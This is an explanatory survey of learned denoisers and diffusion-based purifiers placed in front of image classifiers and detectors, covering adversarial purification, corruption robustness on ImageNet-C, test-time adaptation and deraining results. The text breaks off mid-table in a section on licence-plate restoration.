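# Learned denoisers in front of vision models: what they add to robustness and how they are attacked

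## What does a learned denoiser do in front of a vision model?

A learned denoiser is a neural network that turns a degraded image into a cleaner one. Engineers often place it inside a computer vision system, where the cleaned image goes straight to a second network rather than to a person. This second network, the perception model, may name the object in the picture (a classifier), draw boxes around objects (a detector), label every pixel (a segmenter) or estimate distances (a depth estimator). Denoisers belong to a wider family of restoration networks, which also remove rain, haze and blur or raise an image's resolution.

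There are two reasons to put a learned denoiser in front of a vision model. First, cameras produce noisy, blurred and compressed images, and perception models make more mistakes on these than on clean ones. Second, a classifier can be made to give the wrong label by adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead it that a person barely notices or doesn't notice at all. Researchers have studied these perturbations since about 2013, and a denoiser meant to remove them is called a purifier.

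A learned denoiser f processes the sensor image x before it reaches the perception model g, so the system outputs g(f(x)) instead of g(x). Yuezhang and Wei (2025) point out in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that f may be random. Some denoisers draw fresh noise on every run, so the same x can lead to different cleaned images and sometimes to different labels. The denoiser also runs on every image, including clean ones, and any detail it removes from them is no longer available to g.

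The main attraction of a learned denoiser is that the classifier g doesn't have to be retrained. The usual alternative for adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. It takes considerable computation and works best against the kinds of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes purifiers as working in a "plug-n-play manner", because their training involves neither the classifier nor the attack. Some denoisers are trained with a particular classifier as a guide, but even those can be used with other models. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) trained a denoiser with Inception v3 and then put it in front of a ResNet. On images that carried a strong attack computed on a third network,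 the denoiser raised the ResNet's accuracy from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for a denoiser made specifically for the ResNet. The transferred denoiser lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. These attacks didn't take the denoiser into account, so the results are evidence that a denoiser can serve several models, but they don't show that it is secure.

Most measurements of such pipelines use two public image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images at much higher resolution. Researchers use the unmodified test images to measure ordinary accuracy, the share that a classifier labels correctly. Neither collection includes attacks, so to measure robustness, researchers compute their own perturbations of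 the test images. CIFAR-10 is convenient for this because its small images make it practical to run slow purifiers and the even slower attacks on them.

### From autoencoders to diffusion models

The oldest family of denoisers learns from pairs of images, a degraded copy and its clean original. A denoising autoencoder compresses the degraded image into a code and reconstructs an image from it. Training reduces the pixel difference between the reconstruction and the original. Liao and colleagues credit Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio with first using one against adversarial perturbations, on small images of handwritten digits. On larger images, the code loses fine detail. When Liao and colleagues put a convolutional autoencoder in front of Inception v3, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

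Liao and colleagues addressed this with a U-Net, which adds connections that carry fine detail from the early layers to the late ones. Their U-Net also predicts the noise instead of the picture and subtracts it from the input, so an image that needs no cleaning can pass through almost unchanged. Clean accuracy recovered to 75.3%. It reached 76.2% when they trained the network to reduce the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the cleaned and original images, instead of the difference between their pixels. All these networks depend on the degradations in their training pairs. Liao and colleagues made theirs by attacking 30,000 ImageNet images in seven ways, and they say the denoiser is only as good as that sample of attacks.

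A second family needs clean images only. Its members learn what natural pictures look like, and then look for a natural picture close to the input. PixelDefend, which Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, introduced, relies on an autoregressive model, meaning one that assigns a probability to each pixel value given the values before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

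PixelDefend goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original (16 levels out of 255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments). This greedy procedure is an approximation, because finding the most probable image overall within that distance is intractable. It is also slow, cleaning 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card of the time.

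*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, the method searches by gradient descent for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², restarts several times from different random points, and passes the best G(z) to the classifier in place of x. If the generator cannot produce something close to a perturbed image, the perturbation should be lost. Anything in a clean image that the generator cannot produce is lost too. This may be part of why the method looked good on the paper's two datasets, handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing, which are far easier to imitate than photographs.

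Diffusion models are the third family, and most current purifiers build on them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, designed theirs to generate new images, with no thought of defence. It has a forward process, which needs no learning, and a reverse process, which does. The forward process mixes an image with Gaussian noise e, and a single formula gives the result at any step t:

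$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the image fades as the noise grows. Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. We can calculate from their schedule that at step 100 the image still has about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or about 41 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. At step 1,000 almost nothing of the image remains.

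For the reverse process, one U-Net learns to estimate the noise e in x_t, given x_t and t. Training takes a clean image, picks a random t, adds known noise, and penalises the squared error of the estimate. A reverse step then subtracts a small portion of the estimated noise, rescales the result slightly and, in the standard version, adds a little fresh noise before moving on to t − 1, where the network estimates again from the slightly cleaner image. Repeating this from pure noise generates a new image. Starting instead from a real image with a moderate amount of added noise gives a cleaned version of that image, which is the idea behind DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues.

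One network can in effect denoise images at a thousand noise levels, and its training requires no attacked images. It is slow to run because every reverse step is a full pass through the U-Net.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

A denoiser can serve two aims, and papers have often called both "robustness". One is average accuracy under common corruptions, which are image degradations that were not chosen to cause errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of simulated corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. The usual score divides a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios as a percentage.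 A ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, because it is meant to test how models handle degradations they have not seen before.

The other aim is worst-case accuracy against somebody who picks the change. With y for the correct label and c for a randomly drawn corruption, the two quantities are

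$$\text{average case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\Pr\big(g(f(c(x)))=y\big)\big]$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \Pr\big(g(f(x+\delta))=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big)$$

The symbol ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript ∞ means that the limit applies to each colour value separately. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Red, green and blue values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A change in grey from 128 to 136 would show as a faint edge on a large flat patch, but changes of this size are hard to see when scattered over the pixels of a photograph. Song and colleagues describe them as barely perceptible.

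A CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In a simplified model, the classifier's preference for "truck" near this image is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. If random noise changes each number by up to 8 levels, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 270 times the size of one weight. An attacker with the same limit can choose the sign of every change so that they all lower the sum. This shifts it by 8 × 3,072, or about 24,600 times the size of one weight, which is some 90 times as much as the random noise does. A classifier could therefore label the truck correctly under random noise and still fail under an attack with the same 8-level limit. Real networks are not linear, but the measurements fit this explanation, that many tiny effects add up, rather well. Liao and colleagues attribute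 it to Ian Goodfellow and co-workers.

Song and colleagues report figures for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with and without PixelDefend. In the two gradient attacks, the attacker computes how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) responds to each colour value, then changes every value in the direction that increases the loss, in one step or several smaller ones.

| Change to the test images | ResNet alone | PixelDefend, then ResNet |
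|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Random, up to 8 levels | 87% | 83% |
| Gradient attack, one step | 15% | 46% |
| Gradient attack, several steps | 0% | 46% |

Random noise lowers the undefended ResNet's accuracy by five points, while a repeated gradient attack of the same size reduces it to zero. Tests with noise alone would have made the model look robust, and more random testing would not have helped much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

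The first row of the table shows clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly. The last two rows show robust accuracy, the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the more reliable figure because it is an average, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples give a fair estimate of an average. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case, which is usually intractable to compute, so researchers run the best attack they have. The result is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

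### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy therefore means little without its threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the full model, including its parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send in images and read the answers. They recommend assuming white-box access, following the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The random numbers a denoiser draws afresh on each run may stay hidden, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. Carlini and colleagues also concede that a fixed per-pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

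Attacks differ in whether they account for the denoiser, whatever access the attacker has. A transfer attack computes a perturbation without the denoiser, on g alone or on a substitute network, and then applies it to the whole pipeline g(f(x)). An adaptive attack optimises against f and g together. An attacker can have every parameter of g and still run only a transfer attack, and much confusion in the early literature comes from this case. Liao and colleagues reported "white-box" results for attacks that used the classifier's parameters but ignored the denoiser, and acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the better word. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, objected that even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place.

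PixelDefend's 46% accuracy was also measured against transfer attacks. Song and colleagues tried attacking the whole pipeline, but the attack took about ten hours for 100 images and failed. They took this as a sign that such attacks are hard to find. Four months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported an adaptive attack that reduced accuracy to 9% with the same perturbation budget.

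## Does denoising help with ordinary noise and other image corruptions?

Average accuracy on a fixed set of damaged images is a fair test for common corruptions. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA), and researchers who use diffusion models against these corruptions mostly compare their methods with it. DDA raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C for every classifier tested, but most of the gain comes from images with noise and a few other kinds of fine-grained damage. It does almost nothing for images with fog, low contrast or strong blur.

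### How Diffusion-Driven Adaptation works

DDA needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of images as the classifier, here ImageNet. Neither network changes at test time. The method processes a test image x₀ as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise up to step N of the forward process, which gives x_N.
2. Let the diffusion model take one reverse step from x_t. Call the result the proposal x̂_{t−1}.
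3. Use the same noise estimate ε_θ to guess what the finished image will look like:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

4. Pass this guess and the original test image through a low-pass filter φ_D, which shrinks an image by a factor D (4 by default) and enlarges it again. The filter keeps broad shapes and colours and discards fine detail. Then move the proposal in the direction that makes the two filtered images more alike, with a step size w:

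$$x_{t-1} = \hat{x}_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\lVert \phi_D(x_0) - \phi_D(\hat{x}_0)\rVert_2$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches 0.
6. Run the classifier on the original image and on the adapted one, average the two sets of class probabilities, and output the most probable class.

Step 4 uses guidance because removing corruptions requires adding a lot of noise. *Everything to the Synthetic* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it takes at least 500 of the 1,000 noising steps. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, we calculate that an image at step 500 keeps only about 28% of its contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of about 0.96 on the −1 to 1 scale. A diffusion model that starts from there without guidance will often rebuild a different object. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of guidance on shot noise, the graininess of pictures taken in low light, using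 a ResNet-50 that classified only the adapted image. Accuracy was 19.5% with noising and denoising but no guidance, 20.7% with guidance starting from pure random noise, and 48.7% with the full procedure.

The next table shows their averages, in per cent, over the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Swin and ConvNeXt are families of transformers and modernised convolutional networks, respectively. T marks the tiny version and B the larger base version. DiffPure is the purifier that Nie and colleagues built to counter adversarial perturbations.

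| Classifier | No adaptation | DiffPure | DDA, adapted image only | DDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

The gain shrinks as the classifier gets stronger, from 11 points for ResNet-50 to just under 4 for ConvNeXt-B. This is partly because stronger classifiers have fewer errors left to fix, but DDA also removes a smaller share of those errors, about 7% for ConvNeXt-B compared with about 14% for ResNet-50. For versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, the gains were 2.9 and 3.7 points, so the effect seems to level off at around 3 or 4 points. All these classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, and how much gain would remain on newer ones is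 unknown.

The column for the adapted image alone shows that Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B classify the diffusion output less accurately, on average, than the corrupted picture. The improvement comes entirely from averaging two predictions whose errors differ somewhat.

Gao and colleagues also tested ten other corruption types from a companion benchmark, whose designers picked them to differ from those in ImageNet-C. On these, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered Swin-T's by 0.4 and ConvNeXt-T's by 0.9. It did better on watermarked images, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%.

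### Which corruptions it repairs

Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, broke the average down by corruption type, again at the highest severity and with a ResNet-50. The method they propose builds on DDA. They used five random samples of 100 images per corruption type, or 500 images per type, so each figure has a sampling error of up to about two points and small differences mean little. The rows below are ordered from DDA's largest gain to its largest loss.

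| Corruption | No adaptation | DiffPure | DDA | SteeringTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.0 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Impulse noise | 6.0 | 4.4 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Shot noise | 8.2 | 6.0 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| Pixelation | 30.4 | 24.6 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Frost | 20.8 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 29.4 |
| Glass blur | 5.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
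| Snow | 16.8 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Zoom blur | 21.2 | 9.8 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Defocus blur | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Motion blur | 12.8 | 5.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Brightness | 54.8 | 42.6 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Contrast | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Fog | 21.4 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Average | 18.4 | 12.9 | 31.1 | 31.6 |

The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain, and including elastic distortion and pixelation brings the share to almost 90%. DDA adds about two points on average across the other ten corruption types. A system whose camera is noisy at night could benefit a lot from DDA, while one that mainly has trouble with fog would probably do better without it.

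DiffPure lowers average accuracy, and it brings accuracy on fog down to 1.6%. It also fails on noise, even though it is a denoising method. This is probably because Gao and colleagues ran it from step 150, and a diffusion model removes only about as much noise as the step number implies. If an image was already very noisy before DiffPure added its own noise, the total exceeds that amount and the excess remains. DDA adds so much noise that the original corruption is small by comparison.

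### Why fog is harder than noise

Any image is a sum of patterns of different fineness, or spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry overall brightness, colour and large shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. In natural images the power at frequency f falls off roughly as C/f^α, where C and α are positive constants, whereas Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. After t steps of noising, a pattern therefore stands out from the noise only if

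$$a_t\,\frac{C}{f^{\alpha}} > 1-a_t, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad f < \left(\frac{C\,a_t}{1-a_t}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Adding more noise lowers the spatial frequency above which the noise hides both the image's detail and any damage to it. The diffusion model replaces what was hidden with new detail of the kind it learned from clean photographs. Below that frequency, the image content and any damage to it survive. Denoising therefore tends to remove speckle and compression artefacts, which lie mostly above the limit, but leave fog, low contrast and colour casts, which lie mostly below it.

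Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) found the same division in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, while studying how to train diffusion models on poor-quality images. They trained a network to distinguish noised clean images from noised degraded ones, and measured how much noise it took before the network could no longer tell them apart. Mildly blurred images needed little noise, while images with masked-out regions needed much more. Daras and colleagues also name colour shifts, reduced contrast and fog as hard cases. This supports the mechanism, although it doesn't test DDA.

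DDA's guidance makes the problem worse. At every reverse step, it pulls the broad brightness and colour of the result back towards those of the test image, so if that image is foggy, the guidance restores the fog even where the noise had covered it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that guidance limits adaptation on some corruptions. They also suggest that ImageNet itself may contain pictures much like the foggy and snowy test images, in which case a diffusion model trained on it would tend to leave them unchanged.

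The guidance can amplify the damage. Yu and colleagues show a photograph of a fire salamander corrupted with frost. ResNet-50 classifies it as a garden spider, but the salamander is still among the five most probable classes. After DDA, the frost pattern is stronger, the top prediction is "spider web", and the salamander is no longer in the top 25. This is a single image chosen to illustrate the problem, and on average DDA raised accuracy on frost from 20.8% to 27.6%.

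Blur fits the frequency account less well. It removes fine detail, which a diffusion model should be able to supply, yet accuracy on defocus and motion blur does not improve. The filter seems to be part of the reason, because severe blur also removes medium-sized detail, and the default filter preserves that damage. When Gao and colleagues doubled D from 4 to 8, so that the filter kept only coarser structure, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 19.7% on glass blur and from 32.3% to 41.6% on elastic distortion, but fell from 48.7% to 40.4% on shot noise. The best setting therefore depends on the corruption, and DDA has no way to detect which corruption an image has.

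Low-frequency corruptions were already difficult before diffusion methods. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports the same pattern in classifiers trained on altered images. Training with Gaussian noise makes them more robust to noise and blur, but training with random perturbations of the low-frequency components doesn't make them more robust to fog, and can lower their accuracy on it.

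### Steering the diffusion model with the classifier

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of DDA in *GDA*. They write that its main gains are limited to particular corruptions, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, and attribute this to the low-pass guidance. Their method, Generalized Diffusion Adaptation (GDA), replaces that guidance with three signals. The first uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to compare the image with a text prompt such as "photo-realistic". The second compares small patches of the adapted and original images to preserve content. The third rewards a confident prediction when the classifier's outputs are averaged over slightly altered copies of the image.

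At the middle severity of ImageNet-C, GDA raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 37.3% to 41.7%, Swin-T from 54.3% to 59.4% and ConvNeXt-T from 59.6% to 65.2%. In the same test, DDA lowered Swin-T to 49.7%. Tsai and colleagues limited both methods to 10 reverse steps, which put DDA at a disadvantage because it needs more. They tested DDA with 50 steps on photographs of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet objects. It raised ResNet-50 from 37.0% to 42.0% but lowered a CLIP classifier from 72.7% to 70.6%, while GDA raised the CLIP classifier to 76.5%. This last gain probably overstates GDA's benefit, because GDA's style signal also comes from CLIP, so closely related networks guide the cleaning and classify the result. GDA is also less convenient than a separate denoiser because it needs gradients from the particular classifier behind it.

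SteeringTTA denoises four versions of the image in parallel and regularly scores them using the classifier, without needing its gradients. At first, a version scores well if the classifier gives high probability to the classes it favoured for the corrupted image. Later, the score increasingly favours versions for which the classifier concentrates its probability on one class. The method copies high-scoring versions and discards low-scoring ones. Its average is half a point higher than DDA's.

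Yu and colleagues also tested a version that scores each candidate by the probability of its true label, which wouldn't be available in practice. Even this raised the average only to 33.5%, with fog at 18.2% and contrast at 2.2%, both lower than without adaptation. Better selection doesn't help if all four candidates are still foggy. More progress on these corruptions would probably need a different way of generating candidates.

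### Changes of colour

Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, tested the effect of colour changes alone. They recoloured ImageNet pictures to match the palettes of 20 other images, which leaves the objects intact. They compared three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, with their own non-diffusion purifier, MAEP, a masked autoencoder trained to restore attacked images to their clean originals. Recolouring reduced the diffusion purifiers' accuracy by about twice as much as it reduced MAEP's.

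Chen and Lu attribute this to differences in training. Classifiers usually train on images with randomly altered colours, so they learn to tolerate unusual colours. Diffusion models usually don't, because they would then generate oddly coloured pictures. The purifier moves unusual images towards its own training images, which can undo some of the tolerance the classifier learned.

This can be consistent with the frequency account, in which a colour cast survives purification, if the purifier keeps the cast but damages the texture. Pixel comparisons suggest that this happens. For purified ImageNet images, Chen and Lu report a similarity to the original of 25.5 decibels for both DiffPure and DDA, and 34.8 for MAEP. These figures correspond to a typical error of about 14 levels per colour value on the 0–255 scale for the two diffusion methods and about 5 for MAEP.

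However, they provide little evidence about how DDA handles colour. They tested ImageNet-C's colour-related corruptions, but in those tests they measured accuracy on attacked images and left out DDA because it had already failed against attacks. Its accuracy was 1.4% under transfer attacks with a budget of 4/255. DDA's averaging step probably contributes to this low accuracy, because it gives half the weight to a prediction on the attacked image itself. The paper has no adaptive attacks, so its robust accuracies for the other methods don't measure their security.

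### What it costs in accuracy and time

Guo and colleagues ran clean ImageNet images through DDA's diffusion stage from step 500 and classified only the output. Swin-B's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 61.6% and ConvNeXt-B's from 83.9% to 65.1%, although the pictures looked unchanged. They conclude that diffusion output differs from real photographs in ways that affect classifiers but that people don't notice. Their remedy, Synthetic-Domain Alignment, fine-tunes the classifier on images that have passed through the same diffusion model. This raised accuracy to 67.6% and 70.6%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Unless the fine-tuning corrected the mismatch between real and generated images poorly, that mismatch can't explain the whole loss. Some of the loss may come from information that the noise destroyed. Gao and colleagues noticed invented detail next to a peacock in one of their own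 reconstructions.

DDA's averaging step limits the loss of accuracy on clean images. Chen and Lu measured a drop from 80.9% to 77.9% for a ResNet-50 with DDA, compared with a drop to 70.0% with DiffPure. Losing three points still matters if most of a camera's images are clean, so whether DDA is worth using depends on how often severe noise occurs.

Processing time is a bigger obstacle for most uses. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, DDA took 13.5 seconds per image and DiffPure took 31.7. DDA would therefore need almost eight days to process the 50,000 test images for a single corruption type, which helps to explain why later papers use small samples. A faster sampling method cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but also lowered its ResNet-50 accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. Tsai and colleagues report 3.5 seconds per image for GDA. Newer hardware would shorten all of these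 times, but live video at 30 frames per second allows only about 0.03 seconds per frame.

### Updating the classifier instead

The main alternative leaves the image alone and adjusts the classifier while it is in use, without any labels. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals with an average and a spread stored during training. BN-adapt recomputes these two quantities from the current batch of test images. A method called Tent does the same, and also tunes the layers' scale and shift parameters by gradient descent to make the predictions more confident. It minimises the average entropy over a batch of B images, where p(c | x_i) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c for image x_i:

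$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p(c\mid x_i)\,\log p(c\mid x_i)$$

Gao and colleagues compared Tent with DDA on ImageNet-C, at the highest severity and with one corruption type at a time.

| Method and data | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7 | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| DDA, any order or batch size | 29.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Tent, shuffled images, batches of 64 | 37.8 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
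| Tent, shuffled images, one at a time | 11.4 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| Tent, images sorted by class, batches of 64 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 34.5 |

Tent beats DDA by 8 to 13 points on large, well-mixed batches, with a small fraction of the computation. But Tent can ruin the classifier when images are sorted by class, because a batch containing a single class pushes the network towards predicting that class for everything. Mixed corruptions also cause trouble. ResNet-50 reached only 10.3% when Gao and colleagues pooled all 15 types and recomputed the normalisation statistics across them. DDA avoids these problems because it treats every image separately. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also lists lower sensitivity to batch size and order as an advantage of methods that change the input. Consecutive frames from one camera are much more like sorted data than a shuffled benchmark, so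 this would be a serious advantage for input methods if they were fast enough.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested classifier updates on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. They tested each combination of corruption type and severity separately, in batches of 200. Averaged over the 75 combinations, BN-adapt raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent by 13.3. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%.

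Tent's gains by corruption type partly resemble DDA's. Tent gained 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital damage such as compression, and 5 on weather. Weather effects had reduced this classifier's accuracy less, so there was less to recover. The clearest difference is on blur, where DDA achieves little. The two sets of results come from different datasets and classifiers, so they only suggest that the methods have different strengths. Gao and colleagues expect combining input and model updates to work better than either alone.

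Tent and BN-adapt also did worse than the unadapted classifier in 6 and 7 of the 75 conditions, respectively. These were all mild conditions (slight changes of brightness, light fog, slightly reduced contrast and slight defocus) where the classifier was already at or above 90% and had little to gain. The losses were small, for example 1.1 points for Tent on the mildest brightness change. Adaptation can also hurt larger models. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested several adaptation methods on CLIP with ImageNet-C, and some of them, including methods that use a few labelled test images, sometimes did worse than unadapted CLIP. Guha Majumdar and Saha ask whether estimating reliability for each batch or image could allow the update to be switched off where it isn't needed, but they didn't test this.

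## Why can a restored image look better and be recognised worse?

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 found that removing rain from a picture before object detection usually lowers accuracy. Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO-V3, on clear-weather pictures from car cameras. They tested both on pictures taken in real rain, with and without three deraining networks in front.

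Their score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by more than 0.5, where overlap means the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detector that accepts less confident boxes finds a larger share of the objects (recall, r), but a smaller share of its boxes is correct (precision, p). Average precision is the area under the curve that relates the two:

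$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\,dr$$

The mAP is the mean over the object classes, here vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and traffic signs.

| Input to the detector | Faster R-CNN | YOLO-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Rain, unprocessed | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Rain, after DDN | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Rain, after DeRaindrop | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Rain, after PReNet | 34.3 | 44.4 |

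The clear and rainy pictures show different scenes, so the first two rows give only a rough estimate of how much rain harms detection. YOLO-V3 scores about 3 points lower in rain, and another 5 points lower after PReNet. The drop is largest for pedestrians, where Faster R-CNN's average precision falls from 32.6 in unprocessed rain to 24.4 after PReNet.

In *Single Image Deraining*, Li, Araujo and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison of five derainers and four detectors on two sets of real rainy images, one from cars and one from 154 surveillance cameras. Deraining lowered mAP in 35 of the 40 combinations. The main exception was on the driving images, where the CGAN derainer raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 16.5 to 23.4. On the same images, CGAN lowered YOLO-V3's mAP from 27.8 to 23.8. Li and colleagues put little weight on the exception because Faster R-CNN was the weakest of the four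 detectors on those images before deraining.

The test may have been somewhat unfair to the derainers. Li and colleagues describe the driving images as closest to raindrops on a lens and the surveillance images as closest to rain with mist. Yet they report using derainers trained on rain and mist for the driving images and derainers trained on raindrops for the surveillance images. Unless this is an error in the text, they used the wrong derainers for each set. Hnewa and Radha's result doesn't depend on this, although they also used published derainers without retraining them.

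People judged the derained pictures quite differently when Li and colleagues asked 11 raters to compare versions of 27 real photographs. For rain streaks and for rain with mist, the raters preferred every derainer's output, on average, to the rainy original. They ranked CGAN first on streaks and second on rain with mist. In the detection tests, CGAN gave the lowest mAP of the five derainers in six of the eight pairings of detector and image set. The ratings and detection scores come from different photographs, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the qualities people prefer in a derained image differ from those that help a detector.

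### Newer results in the other direction

Two studies from 2026 report large gains. In *CoRE-UIR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a single network to restore drone images degraded by fog, dust, rain, low light, motion blur or defocus, or by certain pairs of these. They trained a YOLO11s detector on clean images only, froze it, and compared three restorers in front of it. They scored detection by mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

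| Input to the detector | 10,800 simulated images | 500 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.4 | not available |
| Degraded | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| After MoCE-IR | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| After BaryIR | 48.7 | 40.9 |
| After CoRE-UIR | 50.4 | 41.7 |

All three restorers help on both sets, and CoRE-UIR recovers 75.7% of the mAP lost to the simulated degradations. The simulated test images favour it, because its training images were made with the same simulation from other photographs. On real images it gains 4.6 points, but it is unknown what share of the loss that is, because nobody has clean versions of those photographs. The scores pool all the degradations, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gain comes from images with fog or rain.

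Fog is a case where a purpose-built restorer has an advantage over the diffusion methods of the previous section, because the physics is fairly simple. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, give the standard model, which the CoRE-UIR simulation also follows in its essentials:

$$I_{\text{hazy}}(p) = I_{\text{clear}}(p)\,t(p) + A\,\big(1-t(p)\big), \qquad t(p) = e^{-\beta d(p)}$$

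Here t(p) is the fraction of light from point p that reaches the camera, d(p) is the distance to that point, β is the density of the haze, and A is the brightness of the scattered light. A restorer that can estimate t and A can solve for the clear image:

$$I_{\text{clear}}(p) = \frac{I_{\text{hazy}}(p) - A\,\big(1-t(p)\big)}{t(p)}$$

Dividing by t also multiplies any camera noise. If only a fifth of the light gets through, the noise becomes five times as strong, so an object may regain its contrast and still be hard to detect.

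The other positive result concerns licence plates seen at an angle. Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing*, found no plates viewed at more than 60 degrees in three public collections. They therefore simulated steeper views by compressing real plates and stretching them back to a frontal shape, which smears the characters. They trained a U-Net on pairs of original and smeared plates and used it to restore the smeared ones. The table gives the share of characters on Chinese plates that HyperLPR3, a specialised plate reader, recognised correctly.

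| Viewing angle | Unrestored | Restored |
|---|---|---|
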